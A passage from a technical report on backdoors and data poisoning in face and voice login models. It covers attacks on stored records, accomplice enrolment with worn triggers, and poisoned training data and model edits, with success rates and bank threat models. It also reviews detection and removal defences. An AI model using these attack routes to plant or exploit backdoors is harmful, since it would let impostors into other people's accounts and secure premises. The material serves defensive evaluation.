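| Boundary learned from the record | 6–9% | 35–54% | 81–94% |

Across all the variants tested, the attack succeeded in over 70 per cent of cases within ten attempts. When the team designed the glasses on one extractor and used them against another, the rate fell to around 15 per cent, with a range of 5 to 30. Most of these attacks failed because no pair of glasses got the intruder past the first step. Even that rate depended on some access to the target system, which the team used to work out which disguises were likely to pass.

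The simulation also made the attack easier in other ways. Lovisotto and colleagues added the glasses to existing photographs digitally, so nobody had to print and wear them. Their thresholds were lenient for a login, with error rates of 0.9 to 3.0 per cent. They also added only the intruder's pictures to the record, whereas a real owner would keep logging in and adding her own. If Anna logged in ten times before each of Ben's attempts in the example, the average would level off at about 0.10 and Ben's bare face would never pass. Her logins would not protect a system that uses the nearest picture, because Ben's first picture would still be on file.

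### Detecting the drift

Lovisotto and colleagues propose a defence that checks the direction of each update. The system draws an arrow from the average of the record to the new picture and uses cosine similarity to measure the angle between this arrow and the previous one. Ben's pictures all move the record towards his own face, so their arrows point in nearly the same direction. The arrows for Anna's own pictures usually vary more in direction.

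In the simulation, this check caught over 99 per cent of attacks at the second added picture, when the system still accepted less than 6 per cent of the intruder's bare-face pictures. But legitimate changes in a user's appearance can also have a consistent direction. At the threshold where missed attacks and false alarms were equally common, the error rate was 4 to 8 per cent for changes in age, facial hair and pose, and 11 to 15 per cent for glasses. A false alarm need not lock Anna out, since the system can leave the new picture out of her record.

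The check needs two updates, but a system that uses the nearest picture may admit the intruder after one. Anna's own logins would also fall between Ben's, so comparing only consecutive updates could miss him. Asking for a PIN or password before changing the record is a simpler protection, and Lovisotto and colleagues report that Windows Hello does this.

### What this means for poisoned training data

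The product tests support two claims that must both hold for an all-to-one training-set backdoor with a worn trigger to work. An accomplice's enrolment can let other people into a commercial system, and a printed object can get someone past a real camera, sometimes despite a liveness check.

These tests provide no evidence that any vendor's model contains a backdoor, because the attacks exploit weaknesses that clean models already have. This applies to the successful attacks on ArcSoft and a door terminal. The success rates also don't predict how well a trigger would work on a poisoned model, which might respond more reliably or, like the sticky-note model, fail when the conditions change.

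The test results also mean that an attacker who already has a willing accomplice has less reason to poison the training data. Poisoning would still let the attacker use a less conspicuous trigger, such as ordinary glasses, or get into accounts whose owners enrolled honestly.

### Re-enrolling users or replacing the model

The two kinds of poisoning leave the fault in different places, so they need different repairs.

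| | Poisoned record | Poisoned training data |
|---|---|---|
| Where the fault is | one user's stored record | the extractor's parameters |
| What it affects | the account with that record | every system that uses the extractor |
| Repair | delete the record and enrol the user again | replace the extractor |

If Clara enrolled wearing a printed pattern, the operator can delete her record and supervise her as she enrols again with a bare face, so that Ben's copy of the pattern has nothing to match. The operator must also keep covered faces out of future enrolments, or another accomplice can repeat the attack. Changing the model would be a poor substitute for this control, since the pattern worked on all six research extractors. Chen, Shen and colleagues tried to retrain one to resist the pattern, but its normal accuracy soon fell sharply.

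If the extractor is poisoned, re-enrolling a user sends the new picture through the same faulty model. In an all-to-one attack, deleting Clara's record stops Ben from logging in to her account, but the extractor still gives everyone who wears the trigger similar embeddings, which another accomplice could exploit. Re-enrolment does not help against a universal backdoor, such as the one Guo, Tondi and Barni designed.

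The vendor therefore has to replace the extractor with one trained on clean data. Embeddings from two different extractors are not normally comparable, so the operator must also recompute every record from stored photographs or, if it kept only the embeddings, ask all its users to enrol again.

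## What the threat amounts to for banks and payment services

Banks usually rely on face and voice login models trained by other companies, such as phone makers, identity-checking firms and suppliers of call-centre software, so a bank that found a backdoor could seldom retrain the model itself. What an attacker could gain depends on which service uses the model and what else the bank checks.

### Where financial firms use faces and voices

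When a customer opens a banking app with their face, the phone normally does the comparison. If the face matches, the app can use a secret cryptographic key held on the phone to sign a message from the bank. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) describe this design and require the phone to erase the picture, and any data computed from it, immediately afterwards. The bank receives the signature, and sometimes a marker showing that the user passed the local check, but never the face image or the embedding.

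The phone may also send the bank an attestation, a signed statement about the device that can include the manufacturer, any certification and the performance of the biometric sensor. The bank can learn from it which product the customer is using, but not how the manufacturer trained the model.

In a selfie check, a new customer photographs an identity document and then their own face, and software compares the two. Some banks repeat the check when a customer loses a phone and needs to get back into the account. In telephone voice login, the caller speaks and a central system compares the voice with a stored record. In 2023, Guo and colleagues listed HSBC, Chase, First Horizon Bank, Eastern Bank and Navy Federal Credit Union as users of voice identification, though some may have since dropped it. In face payment, a camera at a shop till recognises the customer and the shop charges a linked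 account. Banks can also use face recognition for staff, at doors and workstations.

The table shows the usual arrangements. Contracts differ, and banks seldom publish them.

| Use | Who usually trains the model | What the bank can examine |
|---|---|---|
| Phone unlocking | the phone maker | certificates and attestations |
| Selfie check | an identity-checking vendor | the vendor's test reports, and results on the bank's own test pictures |
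| Telephone voice login | a voice-software vendor | the same, and perhaps the model file if it runs on the bank's servers |
| Face payment | the payment company or its supplier | little, unless the bank runs the service |
| Staff access | the vendor of the door terminal or software | how the product behaves, and the enrolled records |

Even with the model file, a bank could not find a backdoor by reading the parameters. Certification does not rule one out either. *Biometrics Requirements* (2024), from the FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind passkeys, sets criteria for false acceptances, false rejections and accepted spoofs. A backdoored model can meet all of them if the testers do not happen to use the trigger.

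### How poison could reach the model

Poisoning a public dataset requires less access than any other route. According to NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, an attacker with little money could control part of such a dataset. Guo and colleagues describe a more targeted version for voice login, in which the attacker publishes recordings that vendors are short of, such as particular accents or age groups, and waits for a vendor to train on them. They assume the attacker is notified when someone downloads the data, but the notification would not show how many recordings the vendor kept or which banks bought the finished product. The attacker would have to find that out by trying the trigger on one bank after another.

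A contractor who labels training photographs could plant a backdoor by putting one name on existing pictures of people in similar glasses. An insider at the vendor who can edit the training data could change both pictures and labels. NIST suggests ordinary security measures against such tampering, such as access controls, records of where the data came from and checks that nobody has altered it. These measures do little against data that was poisoned before the vendor obtained it.

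An attacker who can alter a model before a bank downloads it doesn't need to poison any training data. *Facial Misrecognition Systems* (2023) describes how to edit a finished face model's parameters so that it makes mistakes only about chosen people. Those people's own faces trigger the backdoor, so nobody has to wear anything. After one such edit, the model classified pictures of the actors Morgan Freeman and Scarlett Johansson as the same person 98.47 per cent of the time. In most of the experiments, accuracy on other people fell by less than 0.05 per cent, so a bank's acceptance test would be unlikely to detect the change.

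If someone tampered with the model after publication, the bank's vendor could detect it by comparing the file's cryptographic fingerprint with the one from the original publisher. This check would not help if the publisher was the attacker. Retraining the model's last few layers on clean data may not help either, since NIST describes backdoors designed to survive it. NIST calls protection against poisoned models from suppliers a critical open problem.

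The remaining route is retraining on customers' pictures. If a vendor improves its extractor with pictures from real logins, an attacker could poison the training data by opening several accounts and logging in to each of them wearing the trigger. The attacker would probably need a lot of pictures, because about 580 poisoned photographs did not produce a useful backdoor in the open-set extractor that Le Roux and colleagues tested.

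NIST's guidelines limit this route for services that follow them. A service may use login samples to update the customer's own record, or for research if the customer explicitly consents, and must then erase them. Lovisotto and colleagues exploited this updating process in their simulation, so their attack remains possible under the guidelines.

### A demonstration with identity photographs

*Machine Learning 102*, a blog post by Schorn (2023) for the security company NCC Group, showed how poisoned data could plant a backdoor in a simplified face login. The model compares the photograph on an identity card or staff badge with one taken on the spot. Schorn likens the system to one the US airport security agency (TSA) was trying out in Detroit and Atlanta. The demonstration comes with code that others can run, but it did not involve the TSA's system or any bank's.

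A bank's selfie check makes the same kind of comparison, between a selfie and the photograph on an identity document, and this limits which backdoors would work there. An all-to-one attack needs the trigger in both pictures, but the document photograph normally won't contain it. An attacker able to forge a document with the trigger in its photograph could instead print their own face on it and pass the comparison without a backdoor.

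A backdoor would help an impostor open an account only if it matched a face with the trigger to a document photograph without it. That requires either a universal backdoor or one prepared for a chosen victim. Schorn's model uses a paired design called a Siamese network. An earlier universal attack on this design succeeded, while those on modern extractors mostly failed, so a bank has good reason to ask its vendor which design it uses.

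### Whose account is exposed

If a system recognizes only a fixed list of people, as a small office's door lock might, the attacker gets the access of the person whose name labels the poisoned photographs. A bank's customer login is normally an open system, so an attacker who wants a particular customer's account would need a backdoor made for a chosen impostor and victim, as in the Freeman and Johansson example.

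An all-to-one backdoor exposes only the accomplice's account, so an attacker cannot use it to empty strangers' accounts. In the earlier example, the trigger glasses let Ben log in as Clara, who had enrolled wearing them, but not as Anna, who had enrolled normally.

The attacker could still do several things with it:

- Clara could sell her account. People who launder money need accounts in other people's names, and a bank may ask for a new selfie before a large transfer to check that the verified customer is still in control. A buyer in the glasses would pass that check without Clara's help, and so would the next buyer.
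- She could dispute her own payments. If Ben sends the money, any login picture that the bank has kept will show someone else's face, which supports her claim that a thief used the account.
- As a bank employee, she could let several outsiders through a staff door on different days. The access log would show only her name.

A customer who wants to let someone else into an ordinary account could just hand over their phone and PIN. The backdoor helps only if the bank requires a live face check or the customer wants to be able to deny involvement. Staff access is more serious because one employee's permissions can be worth far more than one customer's balance.

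A universal trigger would put every customer at risk, including careful ones. Even a low success rate would let an attacker into many accounts. If the trigger opened 1 per cent of accounts, an attacker who tried it once on each of 10,000 accounts would get into about 100. No account would lock, because none would record more than one failure. At a false match rate of 1 in 10,000, an impostor without the trigger who made the same number of attempts would get into about one account.

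NIST recommends making the biometric comparison on the customer's device, because attacks on a central system can reach more people. An attacker could use a universal trigger against a bank's central voice system from any telephone, but would need to be holding a customer's phone to use one against its face unlock.

### What three attempts are worth

Attempts with the real sticky note got through the complete system about 20 per cent of the time when the pictures came from different days. If attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of three succeeds is about 49 per cent (1 − 0.8³).

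NIST's guidelines allow five consecutive failures, or ten if the system has a liveness check that meets their requirements. After that, the system must make the user wait at least 30 seconds before each further attempt. The next table applies the same calculation to these limits.

| Attempts allowed | Trigger that works 20% of the time | Ordinary impostor, 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 49% | 0.03% |
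| 5 | 67% | 0.05% |
| 10 | 89% | 0.10% |

A limit that is more than strict enough for ordinary impostors therefore does little against a trigger that works one time in five. NIST allows up to 100 consecutive failures, including the delayed ones, before the system must switch off biometric login, though it lets agencies set lower limits.

The attempts are unlikely to be independent, however. Ben's three tries all use the same face, the same glasses and probably the same light, and the system compares all of them with the same record of Clara. If that record came from a badly lit picture, every attempt suffers. The figure of 20 per cent is an average, and quite different patterns can produce it:

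| What lies behind the 20% average | Chance of success in three attempts |
|---|---|
| Every attempt has the same separate chance | 49% |
| On one day in four the light suits the trigger and 70% of attempts succeed; on other days 3.3% do | 32% |
| The trigger always works for one intruder in five and never for the others | 20% |

The patterns in the table are invented, but the 70 per cent figure was the success rate for sticky-note pictures taken on the same day. Dependence between attempts can also help the attacker. Someone who learns from each failure, by moving a lamp or straightening the glasses, might have a 20 per cent chance on the first try, 30 on the second and 40 on the third, which would give a 66 per cent chance of getting in within three tries.

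An accomplice can improve the odds further by rehearsing. Clara can log in as herself after each of Ben's failures, which resets the count of failures if the service follows NIST's guidelines. If the trigger works badly, she can ask to enrol again in better light. For an all-to-one attack, the success rate of a single attempt is therefore a poor guide to whether the attack will eventually work.

### What a second factor changes

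NIST's guidelines permit biometrics only together with a physical authenticator, such as a phone that holds a key for that account. Under this rule, an attacker with a universal trigger also needs each customer's phone. If the trigger has a 49 per cent chance of passing the biometric check and the attacker has a 1 per cent chance of obtaining a particular customer's phone, the combined chance is about 0.5 per cent. More importantly, the attacker can no longer try thousands of accounts from one place.

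The second factor does nothing to stop Clara, who can hand Ben her phone or register his as her own.

Account recovery is the weak point. When a customer loses their phone, a bank may accept a selfie as proof of identity and then link the account to a new phone. If an attacker passes that selfie check with a universal trigger, the bank links the attacker's phone, which gives them the second factor too. A bank that wants two independent factors has to keep them separate during recovery, for example by also requiring a code sent to an address it already holds or a visit to a branch.

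### What has happened so far

There is no confirmed public case of a criminal using a poisoned face or voice model to get into a bank account in the main official account of such attacks. NIST's taxonomy, published in March 2025, calls poisoning difficult to carry out in the real world because the attacker needs some control over training. It lists three kinds of target that attackers have actually poisoned:

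- Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from its conversations with Twitter users in 2016, and the company withdrew it within a day.
- Attackers sent millions of emails to try to mislead Gmail's spam filter.
- Someone submitted altered versions of a ransomware program to VirusTotal, a service that checks files for malware, which caused it to misclassify that family of programs.

None of these three cases involved biometrics. In each, the attackers exploited a system that kept learning from new users or samples after its release. Retraining on customer data is therefore the route with the most real-world precedent, although a chatbot that learns from strangers within hours is much easier to poison than a face extractor that a vendor retrains occasionally.

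The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that none has occurred. A login through a backdoor would look like an ordinary successful login. If the customer complained, the bank would probably suspect a stolen phone or a deepfake before it suspected the model, and few banks could check the training data. Banks also have little reason to publish how a fraud worked.

Fraud that needs no poisoned model, by contrast, is well documented. According to NIST, the identity-checking company ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face checks in the second half of 2020 by people trying to claim US unemployment benefits fraudulently. They wore masks, used deepfakes or presented photos and videos of other people. The figure does not measure how many attempts succeeded. NIST also describes a New Jersey man who, according to federal prosecutors, wore different wigs to get fake driving licences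 past ID.me's checks in a $2.5 million fraud.

These cases concern government benefits, but the checks resemble those that banks use to open accounts. The cases also suggest that criminals choose simple methods. NIST gives another example, in which researchers examined 4,600 webpages that a commercial phishing detector could not classify with confidence and found 100 that attackers had altered to deceive it. The attackers had used cropping, masking and blurring instead of the computed patterns common in research.

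New spoofing methods also keep appearing. In *Ghost Attack*, Fitzsimmons and Czajka (2026) revived a 19th-century stage illusion by placing a sheet of glass at an angle in front of the camera, so that it reflected a victim's face from a tablet onto the face behind the glass. They report high match rates on five open-source face models and some success against three liveness models. The attacker needs only a tablet and picture-frame glass, with no access to the model.

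The result is less alarming for banks than it sounds, because the thresholds let in 1 or 5 per cent of ordinary impostors, which is 100 to 500 times the maximum in NIST's guidelines. The face behind the glass was also a photograph on a laptop screen, a common kind of spoof, and the liveness models accepted more than 93 per cent of these pictures as live even without the reflection.

For most criminals, a backdoor is therefore less practical than a photograph or deepfake of one victim, which is available immediately. A backdoor takes months to prepare, may end up in a product that no bank uses, and can disappear when the vendor changes its model. It is more useful to an attacker who already works for a vendor, or one who wants lasting access to a particular institution, because a trigger leaves no forged media for the bank's other controls to find.

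### Which rules require protection against poisoning

Of the main rules and standards that apply to biometric login, only the EU's AI Act explicitly requires protection against poisoned training data, and it probably does not cover customer login.

NIST wrote its *Digital Identity Guidelines* for US government services, so they do not bind private banks. The current authentication volume, from July 2025, requires biometric systems to have a false match rate of 1 in 10,000 or better for all demographic groups, measured with ordinary impostors. It also requires a liveness check for face recognition and forbids voice comparison. The section on biometrics has no rule about poisoned training data, but some of its rules would limit the damage from a backdoor, especially the ban on voice comparison and the requirement for a physical authenticator.

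Independent certification has the same priorities. In July 2026, Biometric Update reported that the Kantara Initiative, which certifies services against NIST's guidelines, had published criteria for the new authentication volume. The main biometric addition concerns injected media.

NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), the taxonomy that lists the poisoning incidents, covers backdoors at length. But NIST describes it as voluntary guidance, so a vendor can ignore it without breaking any rule.

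EU payment law generally requires two independent factors out of three for online payments: something the customer knows, something they have and something they are. Technical standards that have applied since 2019 allow at most five consecutive failed attempts before a block. They also require biometric devices to be very unlikely to accept an unauthorised person. A working backdoor would defeat the purpose of that requirement, but the standards do not mention training data.

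Article 15 of the AI Act requires companies that supply high-risk AI systems to take measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to attacks on training data or on ready-made model components. Schorn noted this provision when the Act was still a proposal, and lawmakers kept it in the final version.

The difficulty is that face and voice login may not count as "high-risk". *Annex III* of the Act lists remote biometric identification as a high-risk use, but excludes systems whose sole purpose is to confirm that people are who they claim to be. Recital 54, an explanatory passage reproduced by the data-protection firm DATUREX GmbH, applies the exclusion to checks made to access a service, unlock a device or enter secure premises. The exclusion therefore appears to cover phone unlocking, selfie login, voice login and one-to-one checks on staff.

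Face payment and some staff doors are harder to classify because they may search many records for a match. The Act defines remote identification as taking place without a person's active involvement, and the European Commission considers that registered visitors actively participate when a corridor recognises them as they walk into a stadium. By the same reasoning, a system that customers look into to pay would probably fall outside the high-risk category too. This reasoning would not cover a bank that used cameras to pick out known fraudsters among people entering a branch, if the law allowed that at all.

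The high-risk duties do not apply yet in any case. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the duties for the uses listed in Annex III now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. On 29 June 2026, the Council approved the amendments that postponed the high-risk duties, according to the Council of the EU's *Timeline*. The amendments took effect on 27 July, the date of Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

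Until then, and probably afterwards for customer login, a bank that wants protection against poisoning has to negotiate it with the vendor. It could ask where the training data and any ready-made models came from, who could edit them, and whether the vendor retrains on customers' pictures. It could also require notice of every model change, since a new version can introduce a backdoor that the version the bank tested didn't have.

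## Experiments on detecting and removing these backdoors

A vendor can honestly answer every question about its training data and still supply a backdoored model, because it may not know that someone poisoned the data. Researchers have therefore tried to find backdoors directly. A defender can filter the training data, intervene during training, examine the finished model, or check each picture or recording at login.

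### Four standard defences against worn objects

When Wenger and colleagues tested worn objects as triggers, they also tried four well-known defences that earlier researchers had evaluated only on digital triggers.

Two defenses, Activation Clustering and Spectral Signatures, filter the training data. Both assume that pictures with the trigger produce unusual activity inside the model. Activation Clustering compares the neurons that different training pictures activate, and Spectral Signatures looks for statistical outliers.

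Neural Cleanse searches the trained model, for each name it can give, for a small change that would make it give that name to any picture. If one name needs a much smaller change than the others, the model probably has a backdoor. STRIP blends the incoming picture with random clean ones at login. Blending should change the model's answer for an ordinary face, but a strong trigger will keep producing the same name.

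The table shows the percentage of backdoored models, poisoned photographs or trigger pictures that each defence found. A quarter of the training data was poisoned, and STRIP was set to flag 5 per cent of normal pictures.

| Object | Neural Cleanse (models) | Spectral Signatures (poisoned photographs) | Activation Clustering (poisoned photographs) | STRIP (trigger pictures) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
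| Dot stickers | 60 | 44 | 43 | 34 |
| Sunglasses | 10 | 41 | 47 | 41 |
| Tattoo, outline | 0 | 43 | 54 | 11 |
| Tattoo, filled in | 0 | 44 | 48 | 21 |
| White tape | 30 | 41 | 41 | 39 |
| Bandana | 0 | 45 | 42 | 39 |

Activation Clustering may have done more harm than good, because its false positive rate was 58 to 74 per cent. If it removed 66 per cent of 428 clean photographs and 46 per cent of 143 poisoned ones, about 146 clean and 77 poisoned photographs would remain, and the poisoned share would rise from 25 to 35 per cent.

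### Why real objects got past them

Wenger and colleagues attribute the data filters' failure to the assumption that poisoned pictures cause unusual activity in the model. They found that neuron activations for pictures with a worn object had a correlation of between 0.33 and 0.86 with those for clean pictures, where 1 is perfect agreement. They suggest that a face model may already represent real objects such as sunglasses, whereas a square of random pixels is new to it.

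This is probably only part of the reason. Sunglasses had the lowest correlation of the six objects in the model's last fully connected layer, yet Activation Clustering detected them hardly more often than the other objects. The amount of poison may matter as much. With a quarter of the data poisoned, about three-quarters of the pictures labeled with the target's name were poisoned, so a filter for outliers could easily flag the genuine photographs instead.

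Neural Cleanse searches for an unusually small change to the image that has the same effect as the trigger. A bandana covers much of the face, so the change that imitates it may not be unusually small. But trigger size does not explain why the method found most of the dot-sticker backdoors and none of the tattoo ones.

STRIP works only if the trigger stays visible after the picture is blended with another face. Bright digital patterns stay visible, but worn objects fade into the other face, so the model gives a range of names, as it would for a normal picture.

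Removing the photographs that Spectral Signatures flagged and retraining from scratch lowered the attack's success rate by less than 2 percentage points, probably because the filter missed too many poisoned photographs. If it catches 44 per cent of 143, 80 remain, and Wenger and colleagues had found that about 76 could be enough to plant the backdoor.

### Newer filters for training data

Vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, can look for triggers without relying on the face model's internal activity. In *From Detection to Correction*, Wahida, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2025) had five such models check each picture for signs of tampering, such as stickers, unnatural make-up, or hats and glasses that seemed digitally inserted. The system flagged a picture if at least three models reported something suspicious.

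The test used 100 pictures from each of three collections, two of faces and one of everyday objects. The models' combined vote caught all 37 poisoned pictures, 27 of which were faces. It also flagged 5 of 90 clean pictures in the first face collection and 1 of 83 in the second. With only 27 poisoned faces tested, the true miss rate for faces could still be about 10 per cent. Individual models varied widely. On the first face collection, Claude Sonnet 4 flagged 48 per cent of the clean pictures, while GPT-4.1 made no mistakes. Both models date from 2025, so these results are weak evidence about current ones.

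The more basic problem is that the filter is prompted to look for signs of editing, and the test used digital triggers. An attacker who photographs friends in real sunglasses leaves no such signs. If the prompt covered all glasses instead, the filter would flag every honest person who wears them.

Wahida and colleagues then try to repair the flagged pictures. Software adjusts the pixels until a second classifier, trained only on clean data, gives the name on the label. This worked for every poisoned picture, but the changes were large. The most altered pixel in each picture moved by an average of 57 out of 255 brightness levels in one face collection and 85 in the other. Changes that large can often make a classifier give any chosen name, so the right answer does not prove that the trigger is gone.

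The repair also assumes that the label is correct. In a poison-label attack, it would make the model even more likely to recognise the picture as the victim. Deleting flagged pictures is safer, and a developer with millions of photographs can do without a few per cent of them. The number of queries is a bigger obstacle, since checking 5.8 million faces with five models would take 29 million.

A liveness model's training data needs checking too. A search for visible tampering would probably miss the poison that Iwamatsu and colleagues hid in correctly labelled live pictures.

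For voice, Mohammadi, Sood and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Backdoor Triggered and Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks in Voice Authentication Systems*, designed a filter against one particular trigger, which raises the pitch of the speech and hides a short, high beep in it. The filter looks for bursts of energy at the beep's frequency and gives each recording a score:

score = w₁ × pitch + w₂ × high-frequency energy + w₃ × (variance of pitch / pitch) + w₄ × (variance of that energy / that energy)

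The weights w₁ to w₄ are tuned in advance. The filter combines the scores of an account's ten recordings, then accepts the account, flags it or sends it for manual review. A neural network then checks the accounts again and also looks for accounts in which an attacker has replaced half the recordings.

After filtering, the reported attack success rates are 4.2 per cent on LibriSpeech, 11.1 per cent on VoxCeleb and 15.2 per cent on the two combined. Mohammadi and colleagues compare these with 95 to 100 per cent without the defence, but that baseline comes from an earlier study that used one-second recordings, while theirs used three-second ones. The new rates may also come from very few accounts, since they match 1 successful attack in 24, 1 in 9 and 7 in 46.

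This filter would affect honest customers. Its first stage flagged or held for review about 7 per cent of trigger-free accounts in LibriSpeech and 9 per cent in VoxCeleb. Because the score rises with pitch, people with naturally high voices could be affected most.

The filter would probably miss triggers that contain no beep, such as a synthetic voice, a room's echo or the delayed frequencies that Xiong and colleagues used. It also couldn't measure high-frequency energy on a traditional telephone line, which doesn't carry the frequencies above 4,000 hertz that the filter checks.

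### Removing the names learned fastest

Le Roux and colleagues propose a defence that acts during training, called Early Identity Pruning. It assumes that the model learns a poisoned identity sooner than a genuine one, because the trigger looks the same in every picture. It works in three steps:

1. The training software records how often the model correctly predicts each person in the training set.
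2. After 500 batches, it deletes the person with the highest accuracy from the data and resets the counts.
3. It repeats this every 500 batches until it has deleted ten people.

On all five extractor designs, the attack's success rate had fallen to zero by batch 3,000, when the software had deleted at most six people from the training data. The finished models were about as accurate as normally trained ones, so losing nine innocent people out of some 85,000 did little harm.

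This is the strongest result so far for open-set login, because it stopped an all-to-one backdoor from forming in the kind of extractor these systems use. The method needs no clean model, and because it does nothing at login, it does not turn away people who wear glasses. Developers should not copy the published pseudocode literally, because one line selects the person with the lowest accuracy, while the text and the comment beside it call for the highest.

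The defence has three important limits. First, Le Roux and colleagues observed the faster learning when they trained extractors from scratch, but their main attacks fine-tuned clean extractors. A clean extractor already recognises most of the people in its training data, so the poisoned identity would probably start with one of the lowest accuracies and not stand out as a fast learner.

The amount of poison may also matter. In 500 batches of 1,024 pictures, an average person appears about six times. At the 5 per cent poison rate used in the main attacks, the poisoned identity appears about 25,600 times, so the speed of learning may come partly from repetition. At 0.05 per cent, the lowest rate at which the attack worked, it would appear about 256 times and might be harder to single out.

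Finally, the defence relies on all the poisoned samples having one person's label. If the labels were shuffled, deleting ten people's samples would remove almost none of the poison. An attacker who knew about the defence could also split the poisoned samples among a few dozen people's labels.

### Searching a finished model for its trigger

A buyer who has only the finished model cannot filter its training data. *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks* (Raj, Pal and Arora, 2021) describes a way to search the model for a wearable trigger. The method assumes the trigger resembles something in a library of common accessories, and it needs some clean pictures but no poisoned ones.

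It first computes a pattern v that makes the model give a chosen name t to any face. The best pattern minimises the average, over 200 clean pictures x, of

loss(x + v, t) + λ₁ × roughness(v) + λ₂ × size(v)

The last two terms favour smooth, compact patterns, which are more likely to resemble a real object. The software then finds the position and scale at which each accessory in the library best matches the pattern, and pastes the accessory onto test faces at that position and scale. It ranks the accessories by how often they cause the model to output the name t.

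Raj and colleagues trained 50 models with one trigger each, such as a hat, a false moustache or sunglasses, and 10 models that responded only to two objects together. Their library contained similar objects but not the exact triggers. The table compares their method with brute force, which tries each object at many positions and sizes. All figures are percentages.

| Test | Right type and colour among the top five: new method / brute force | Best object works on over 80% of faces: new method / brute force |
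|---|---|---|
| Library of 50 accessories | 74 / 56 | 92 / 82 |
| Library with 101 extra objects | 68 / 38 | 96 / 84 |
| Two objects needed together | 20 / 0 | 80 / 10 |

The second column of results is more useful to a defender, because any object that reliably activates the backdoor shows that one exists, even if the object's colour differs from the real trigger's.

These figures assume the defender already knows which name the attacker chose. Otherwise, the software must repeat the search for every name to decide whether a model has a backdoor. In a test on 10 clean and 10 backdoored networks, the reported detection rate was 94 per cent, although a share of 10 networks must be a multiple of 10 per cent. The false positive rate was 50 per cent. At these rates, if 1 model in 100 had a planted backdoor, only about 2 per cent of the flagged models would have one. Raj and colleagues attribute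 the false alarms to accidental backdoors, which an operator might also want to know about.

The method does not directly apply to open-set login, because an extractor has no list of names for it to search. The accessories were also pasted onto photographs in both training and testing, so the results may be misleading for objects that people actually wear.

In the doctoral thesis *Performing And Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Face Recognition Algorithms*, Unnervik (2024) instead looked for unusual patterns in a model's parameters. The method compares an unknown model's parameters with the distribution of parameters in models known to be clean. A vendor that trains many similar models could make this comparison, but a bank that buys one product normally could not.

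Backdoors can survive attempts to remove them. Mohammadi and colleagues report that attacks using the pitch-and-beep voice trigger still succeeded about 45 per cent of the time after further training on clean recordings, and about 65 per cent of the time after pruning, which deletes neurons that normal recordings do not activate. An attacker allowed several attempts would still have a good chance of getting in, so replacing the model is safer than repairing it.

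### Comparing two models at login

Unnervik and colleagues designed a defence called model pairing specifically for open-set recognition. It runs the same login picture through two extractors that are assumed not to share a backdoor. If a trigger makes one mistake Ben for Anna, the other should still recognise Ben's face, and the two will disagree.

Embeddings from different extractors are not directly comparable, so the method first translates one into the other's format:

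translated embedding = W × e + c

Here e is the first model's embedding, and the matrix W and vector c are learned from unlabelled face pictures. The system then computes the cosine similarity between the translated embedding and the second model's embedding, and flags the picture if the similarity is too low.

Unnervik and colleagues tested ten combinations of models and triggers. The table shows the trade-off between flagging honest users and missing triggers.

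| Ordinary pictures flagged | Trigger pictures missed, average | Lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4% | 0 to 13% |
| 1% | 22% | 1 to 49% |
| 0.1% | 59% | 14 to 91% |

A bank could hardly reject 1 login in 20 for this reason alone, but it could ask those customers for another form of identification.

The system might flag people wearing glasses more often than others, even when neither model has a backdoor. With two clean models, at the setting that flagged 5 per cent of ordinary pictures, it flagged 13 to 31 per cent of pictures with the trigger pattern, because the pattern alone made the models disagree. At the 1 per cent setting, it flagged at most about 4 per cent of pictures with the pattern. The study did not test glasses, only a digital checkerboard and a digital square.

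Le Roux and colleagues say that at least one of the two models must be known to be clean. The experiments suggest a weaker condition, that any backdoors in the two models must differ, because pairs in which both models had a backdoor also gave results within the ranges in the table. Two vendors that train on the same public dataset may not meet this condition. Poison in that dataset could teach both models to link the same trigger to the same person, and both would then give the same wrong answer.

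The tests covered only one-to-one backdoors, in which a chosen impostor logs in as a chosen victim. Le Roux and colleagues expect model pairing to work against all-to-one attacks too. It might work better there, since both the accomplice at enrolment and the intruder at login would have to get past it. If each had a 22 per cent chance of doing so, and the two chances were independent, the attack would succeed about 5 per cent of the time.

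Wahida and colleagues also use their vision-language models and pixel repair at login. The repair needs the person's true identity, which the system has yet to establish. If the repair used the claimed identity instead, it would alter an intruder's picture until the picture matched the victim. A safer response to a flagged picture is to ask the user to remove the suspicious object and try again.

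### What an evaluator can check today

None of these newer studies reports a test against an attacker who designed the poison to avoid the defence. Most of the defences also require access that a bank or an outside tester does not have. The checks in the next table are simpler, and the evaluator can run them or ask the vendor for evidence.

| Check | What experiments have measured | What is only recommended |
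|---|---|---|
| Trace the training data and ready-made models to their sources | None of the experiments above measured how much poison this catches | Keeping records of sources and changes, and avoiding shared data in paired models |
| Limit the pictures per person in the training data | One attack with a single false label worked with about 2,900 poisoned photographs and failed with about 580 | The limit itself, which Le Roux and colleagues inferred from this result |
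| Enrol users without accessories | With the trigger on only one of two faces, universal attacks matched at most 15.2% of pairs | Supervised enrolment with a bare face as protection against all-to-one attacks |
| Try common objects on pairs of different people | On a fixed list, many accessories set off a bandana backdoor, but other sunglasses rarely set off a sunglasses one | Using such a test to screen a vendor's extractor |
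| Repeat the test on different days | A sticky note worked about 70% of the time within a day and 20% across days | The number of days and conditions to cover |

A limit of 500 pictures per person would have kept a single-label attack smaller than the one that failed with 580 photographs. A different extractor or batch size might need a lower limit, and an attacker who shuffled the labels would avoid the limit altogether.

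The enrolment rule should also apply whenever the system updates a stored record. Otherwise an accomplice could enrol with a bare face and add the trigger later through ordinary logins, and a check for gradual drift might not catch a one-time change. The rule disadvantages people who always wear glasses, because their logins will differ from their enrolment picture. An evaluator should measure their false rejection rate separately.

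For the object test, the evaluator photographs volunteers without accessories, then with various glasses, hats, scarves, stickers and hand-held objects, one at a time. The model should not match two different people just because they have the same object. Ten volunteers make 45 pairs per object, so 26 objects give 1,170 comparisons. Comparing photos of each person with an object to photos of the others without it also tests for a universal trigger.

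A high match rate does not prove that there is a backdoor, since pasted glasses made many faces match even on clean extractors. The evaluator therefore needs a second, independently trained model for comparison. These invented results show how to read such a test:

| Object on both faces | Pairs matched by the vendor's model | Pairs matched by the second model | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
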